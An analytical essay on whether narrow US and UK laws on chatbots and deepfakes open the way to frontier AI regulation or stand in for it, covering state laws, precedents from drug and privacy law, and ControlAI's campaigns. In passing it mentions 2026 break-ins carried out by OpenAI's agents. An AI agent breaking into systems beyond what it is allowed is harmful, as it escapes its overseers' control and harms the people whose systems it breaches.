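A law on chatbots or deepfakes could help a separate frontier law pass later by giving legislators wording to copy and campaigners practice at working together. It could also hinder one by letting a government claim that it has already regulated AI. People who worry about catastrophe have built campaigns on each possibility, with little evidence about which is more common.

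### How a narrow law could open the way

Legislators can widen a duty once it exists. If a state already makes chatbot companies test for risks to children, report incidents and hire auditors, it has settled who may audit, what companies must publish and what happens if they lie. Extending these rules to another danger takes less work than writing them from scratch.

In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer at Common Sense Media, compares an AI product to a child's car seat, which must be tested. The original version of AB 1064, the California chatbot bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required safety audits. Weiss thinks such testing would benefit adults too, and Transformer suggests it could help address the risks of chemical weapons and loss of control if regulators applied it broadly.

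Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, would rather regulate how companies design their products than ban each harm after it appears. She thinks this approach handles unforeseen risks better. She also points out that flattery and manipulation work on adults as well as children.

This argument is stronger for manipulation than for weapons. Testing procedures may carry over to weapons risks, but most of the expertise doesn't. A tester who checks whether a chatbot flirts with a thirteen-year-old learns nothing about whether it can help design a pathogen.

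In eleven months, California went from requiring notices and a crisis protocol for chatbots under SB 243 to requiring risk assessments and audits under Adam's Law. But both laws are about chatbots. In the bundled bills of 2026, the child safety provisions drew on frontier rules, rather than the other way around.

A narrow law can also give a regulator staff who understand AI. So far, though, states have tended to assign narrow laws and frontier oversight to different offices. In California, frontier developers report incidents to the emergency services office, while prosecutors enforce the chatbot law. In Illinois, the emergency management agency suggested changes to the frontier bill, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.

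Weiss also claims that concern for children "caused safety to become a conversation in AI", when politicians had been talking about winning a race with China. That is plausible, but the effect of this concern is hard to separate from that of the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents, which gave politicians another reason to talk about safety.

### How it could take the place of a wider one

In July 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked when Britain would have AI regulation, since its AI Security Institute can't compel companies to cooperate. The minister replied that the government legislates where it needs to and had "done so through the Online Safety Act" (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). That Act deals mainly with what people encounter on online services and doesn't require developers to test whether a model can help build a weapon.

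This is an example of the substitute argument, but a single exchange can't show that the Online Safety Act prevented a frontier law. The minister also said the government preferred separate rules for each sector, so it would probably have given another answer if the Act had never passed.

Narrow bills also compete with frontier bills for legislators' time. In 2026, Ted Cruz cancelled a Senate committee session on AI to focus on child safety. States passed many more chatbot laws that year, while the number of new frontier laws fell from two to one. White House opposition to state frontier bills could explain that fall equally well.

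Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told Transformer that he was glad policymakers took child safety seriously, but feared a patchwork of laws that each treat a different risk in a different way. Developers could spend their effort reconciling these laws and still leave gaps between them. He would prefer federal rules on transparency and auditing that cover risks to children among other risks.

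A harm-specific law such as a ban on companion chatbots for minors may protect a fifteen-year-old from an unhealthy attachment, but the company can still sell adults the same model, with the same ability to find software vulnerabilities or explain laboratory methods.

Hoes and Gilardi found that talk of extinction doesn't distract people from present harms. This is of little help here, because the argument that harm-specific laws take the place of frontier regulation is that present harms distract from catastrophic risks, and it concerns legislators' time more than the public's worries.

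### The order in which states acted

If narrow laws lead to frontier laws, states that passed narrow laws should be more likely to pass frontier laws afterward. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* lists five states with chatbot laws in 2025: California, Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) adds Washington, Oregon, Idaho and Iowa as of early May 2026, with Connecticut about to follow. The lists use different definitions, so this table shows only the main cases.

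| State | Harm-specific laws | Frontier rules |
|---|---|---|
| California | Deepfakes, 2019; companion chatbots, 13 October 2025 | SB 53, 29 September 2025 |
| New York | Companion chatbots, spring 2025 | RAISE Act, December 2025 |
| Illinois | AI therapy, 2025; companion bill unfinished in June 2026 | SB 315, July 2026 |
| Connecticut | Companion chatbots, in SB 5, 2026 | Whistleblower protection only, also in SB 5 |
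| Utah | Chatbots, 2025 | Bill set aside, February 2026 |
| Maine, New Hampshire | Chatbots, 2025 | None |
| Texas | Election deepfakes, 2019 | None |
| Minnesota | Election deepfakes, 2023; nudification tools, 2026 | None |
| Washington, Oregon, Idaho, Iowa | Companion chatbots, 2026 | None |

Knowing that a state has a sexual deepfake law is almost no help in predicting whether it will pass a frontier law. All three states with a full frontier law already had a deepfake law, but 45 states had one by the middle of 2025, so three states picked at random would all have had one about 72% of the time.

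Chatbot laws seem more closely linked to frontier laws. Two of the three states with frontier laws were among the five with chatbot laws in 2025. If three states were picked at random, at least two would be among those five only about 2% of the time. But those two states are California and New York, which are rich, populous and Democratic-controlled, and have well-staffed legislatures. Those features could lead a state to pass both kinds of law even if neither law helped the other pass.

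The dates also fit the stepping-stone argument badly. California's frontier law came before its chatbot law. New York's chatbot rules came first, but the legislature passed the RAISE Act within months of them, so the act's sponsors had probably begun work before the rules passed. Illinois finished its frontier law while its bill on companion chatbots was stalled. The Secure AI Project's witness in Illinois argued from the risk of catastrophe rather than harm to children, telling senators that three leading companies had found their own models could give meaningful help with a biological weapon.

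Connecticut put both kinds of rule in one statute, so its example can't show whether harm-specific laws lead to frontier regulation. Brennen notes that legislators took only the whistleblower clause from the California and New York model and left out risk assessments, incident reports and audits. Texas gives the idea even less support. It was one of the first two states to legislate on election deepfakes, but according to MultiState, the sponsor of its broader 2025 AI bill had to drop many of the duties on private companies.

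Foreign examples don't show a consistent order either. The European Union put duties on developers of the most capable models before it banned nudification tools. South Korea passed a general AI law in December 2024, three months after its deepfake amendment, but its legislators had been working on general AI bills for years.

There are only three frontier laws, so this evidence cannot rule out a modest effect in either direction. It does count against strong versions of both arguments, because most states with harm-specific laws have not passed frontier laws, and California, New York and Illinois passed theirs despite having harm-specific laws.

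The evidence that harm-specific laws lead to frontier regulation is somewhat better for individual sponsors. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar wrote the TAKE IT DOWN Act together, and in 2026 they were negotiating a frontier bill with John Thune. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sponsored both the GUARD Act on chatbots and a bill to test advanced models. Working together may have helped, but Hawley and Blumenthal introduced both of their bills in 2025, so neither bill resulted from passing the other. Neither frontier bill had become law by early December 2026.

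### Drugs and privacy

American drug regulation is a good precedent for the stepping-stone argument. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 mostly dealt with adulteration and false labels, and didn't require companies to show that their drugs were safe. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed more than a hundred people, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration could seize it only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. The agency had been asking for a stronger law since 1933. Congress passed one in 1938 that required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

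In privacy, by contrast, a series of narrow federal laws had not led to a general one by 2025. Congress protected video rental records in 1988, after a newspaper published a list of the videos that the Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork had rented. It restricted access to motor-vehicle records in 1994, after a stalker used them to find the actress Rebecca Schaeffer and murdered her. Separate laws on health, financial and children's privacy followed.

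The drug law left an agency whose officials knew the limits of their powers and wanted more. The privacy laws divided the problem among different authorities, and each law resolved the embarrassment that had prompted it. The two cases also differed in other ways, including the number of deaths. Still, American AI law currently looks more like privacy law, with intimate images handled by the FTC, chatbots by state prosecutors and frontier incidents by emergency offices.

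An early, weak frontier law could also take the place of a stronger one. Jon Iwry, who studies AI accountability at the University of Pennsylvania, told Capitol News Illinois that the real question about such laws was whether they would be a "springboard" or would lock in modest standards for the long term. Engine reports that OpenAI has praised the Illinois law as a kind of "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set a standard that everyone else follows. If that happens, it matters a great deal how strict those states' initial standards are.

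### ControlAI drops deepfakes

The British campaign group ControlAI has campaigned on both concrete harms and catastrophic risk. From December 2023 to June 2024 it sought a ban on deepfakes that would cover everyone who helps make them, including the developers of the AI models. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* lists the results: endorsements from 64 British legislators, a supportive motion in the Scottish Parliament, draft bills for two countries, and a coalition made up mainly of organisations that don't work on AI risk. The ban did not become law during the campaign. When Britain later made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes, the End Violence Against Women Coalition credited other campaigners.

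ControlAI then turned to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In December 2024 its staff began asking legislators for meetings, telling them plainly about the risk of extinction and inviting them to sign a statement. By May 2026, 125 had signed, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to lgonza's *How Effective Is ControlAI's Parliamentary Outreach?*. Nearly half of the undecided politicians the staff met agreed to sign.

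That is roughly eight signatures a month, compared with about nine for the deepfake campaign. The two campaigns asked for different things and may have had different numbers of staff, but extinction doesn't seem to have been a much harder subject to raise in private. lgonza belongs to a group that collaborates with ControlAI and declares the conflict of interest. According to the assessment, ControlAI also started in December 2024 without a single parliamentary contact, which is odd because it had gained the support of 64 legislators six months earlier. An election in between had removed many MPs, but not members of the Lords. If some of the same people signed both times, the deepfake campaign did help build support for the later one. Comparing the two lists of names would show whether they did.

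*The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, a post by the person who devised the new plan, treats these signatures as proof that experts were wrong to recommend "current issues" instead. A commenter objected that only 35 of the 112 signatories at that point were among the 650 members of the House of Commons, and that 33 MPs had just signed a motion about chatbots that harm children and vulnerable adults. The commenter also looked up five of the signatories and found that only one had spoken publicly about superintelligence. A signature may be weak evidence of what a politician will work on.

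Some supporters have since proposed or backed legislation. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. In September he introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Bills from members outside the government very rarely become law. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused, though it was considering narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

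On 30 November Burnham told a Commons committee that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point". He wants an international agreement on human control, transparency, independent checks and misuse, and will put it at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 next year, Self (2026) reports in *Burnham*. The September letter had asked him to use the G20 for a treaty. It is impossible to say how much ControlAI contributed, because he had also just met the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the AI Security Institute had written to him that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to control them.

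Britain's welfare department had also suffered a cyberattack shortly before, and Burnham said AI tools had enabled it. The warnings led to a cabinet committee and a diplomatic plan, while the attack led to the only legislative change he announced that day, an amendment committing the government to review whether new cybersecurity rules should cover its own services.

ControlAI's opponents in this dispute, who would start with everyday harms, can cite better legal results, but these are not a clean test of the two strategies. Encode has campaigned against sexual deepfakes and also backed SB 53, which became law. Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, which both came to AI through children and families, signed the September 2026 letter asking the Senate for binding frontier standards. These are the allies we would expect if the stepping-stone argument is right. However, American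 state legislators can pass a bill without the government's permission, which British backbenchers can seldom do, so comparing SB 53 with Sobel's bill gives better evidence about the two political systems than about the two strategies.

The message tests don't settle the dispute either, because they measured what persuades the public, whereas ControlAI mostly talks to politicians one at a time. A campaign could reasonably address both audiences.

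### Is it honest to use one cause for another?

Another commenter on the *Spectre* post called ControlAI's deepfake campaign misleading, saying that it exaggerated the danger with cherry-picked statistics and that its real purpose was probably to slow AI down. The commenter also thought that if AI posed no risk of extinction, the downsides of regulating it heavily because of deepfakes would far outweigh the benefits.

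The post's writer replied that people use deepfakes for sexual abuse, fraud and harassment, that one photograph is enough to make one, and that a longer policy report contained the arguments. He asked to see the cost-benefit case. He also made a charge of dishonesty in return, against people who work on AI policy and believe in extinction risk but don't make that belief clear. His own account gives the charge against him some support, since he says ControlAI took on short campaigns, including this one, "to get things going funding-wise".

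A campaigner can honestly have two reasons for supporting a bill. Someone who would support a deepfake ban even if it did nothing about catastrophe can argue for it in good faith, and should mention their concern about catastrophe if asked. Campaigners are being dishonest if they exaggerate the smaller harm or let allies believe that addressing it is their only purpose. Bereaved parents in particular are entitled to know what else their testimony might be used for.

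Concealment is also a practical risk. The child-safety groups that left OpenAI's California coalition over its funding might react similarly to a hidden campaign about extinction. Opponents would find the concealment easy to attack.

Open campaigns, too, have to keep together people with different aims. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads ControlAI's campaign to have superintelligence recognised as a security threat, told Ahmed (2026) that success would also include serious investment in Britain's own AI. Some people who fear superintelligence would rather nobody invested in it. But Berger has stated her aim publicly, so anyone who joins her can decide whether they object to it.
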